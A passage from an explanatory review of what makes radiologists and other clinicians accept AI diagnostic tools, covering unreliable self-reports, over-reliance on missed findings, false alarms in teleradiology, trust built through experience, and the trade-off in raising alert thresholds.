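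Self-reports on this subject are also unreliable. Only four of the 65 teleradiologists said they look less carefully at a scan when the tool finds no bleed. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of behaviour, because people may be unaware of their carelessness or unwilling to admit it. Readers in the eye-tracking experiment overlooked more cancers when the AI had missed them too, but a questionnaire might well not have revealed this.

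Physicians can also be more cautious in practice than in a test. McIntosh and colleagues (2021) had physicians choose between radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer made by a machine-learning program and plans made by people, without telling them which was which. The physicians preferred the program's plan 83% of the time when reviewing past patients, but 61% of the time when choosing for a patient they were about to treat. Distrust of AI cannot easily explain the drop, since the physicians did not know the source of the plans and considered the program's plans acceptable about as often in both settings. Real responsibility seems to have changed their choices. Planning treatment is a different task from reading images, but the result is a reason to doubt any forecast of adoption based on a simulation.

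### What wins acceptance

Few false alarms and a clear saving of time are the best-supported reasons for radiologists to accept a tool, because those who used one every day complained most about false alarms and the lack of time saved. Both depend on the setting as well as the software. If the teleradiology tool had kept the same sensitivity and specificity at Savage's centre, where about 21% of scans showed a bleed, it would have raised fewer than one false alert for every two correct ones. Radiologists at one hospital may therefore dislike a tool that radiologists elsewhere like.

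For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry and colleagues (2022) interviewed clinicians who used a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians could come to trust it without a deep understanding of machine learning, through their own experience, endorsement by experts and evidence that it worked. The program analyses health records, so the finding may not fully apply to images. But it agrees with the breast ultrasound experiment, in which clinicians trusted a program more after using it but no more when it showed them additional detail.

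Reasons matter most when the physician and the tool disagree. The radiologists in the staging study used explanations mainly in those cases, and the lung radiologists had to work out reasons for themselves. But a physician who has dismissed dozens of false alerts may not open the explanation of the next one. A manufacturer that wants physicians to read its explanations may therefore have to reduce false alarms first.

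None of these routes to acceptance ensures that a tool deserves it. Physicians learn little about rare errors from experience, and colleagues who endorse a tool may have no better information. The teleradiologists noticed false alarms more than missed bleeds. In their comments, 22 complained about false alarms and only four mentioned missed bleeds, although the tool had missed about a quarter of all bleeds in the earlier evaluation. If a manufacturer raised the alert threshold to satisfy users, it would get fewer complaints, but the tool would miss more bleeds. A department can find missed bleeds only by checking the tool's results against final diagnoses, including for scans on which it raised no alert.
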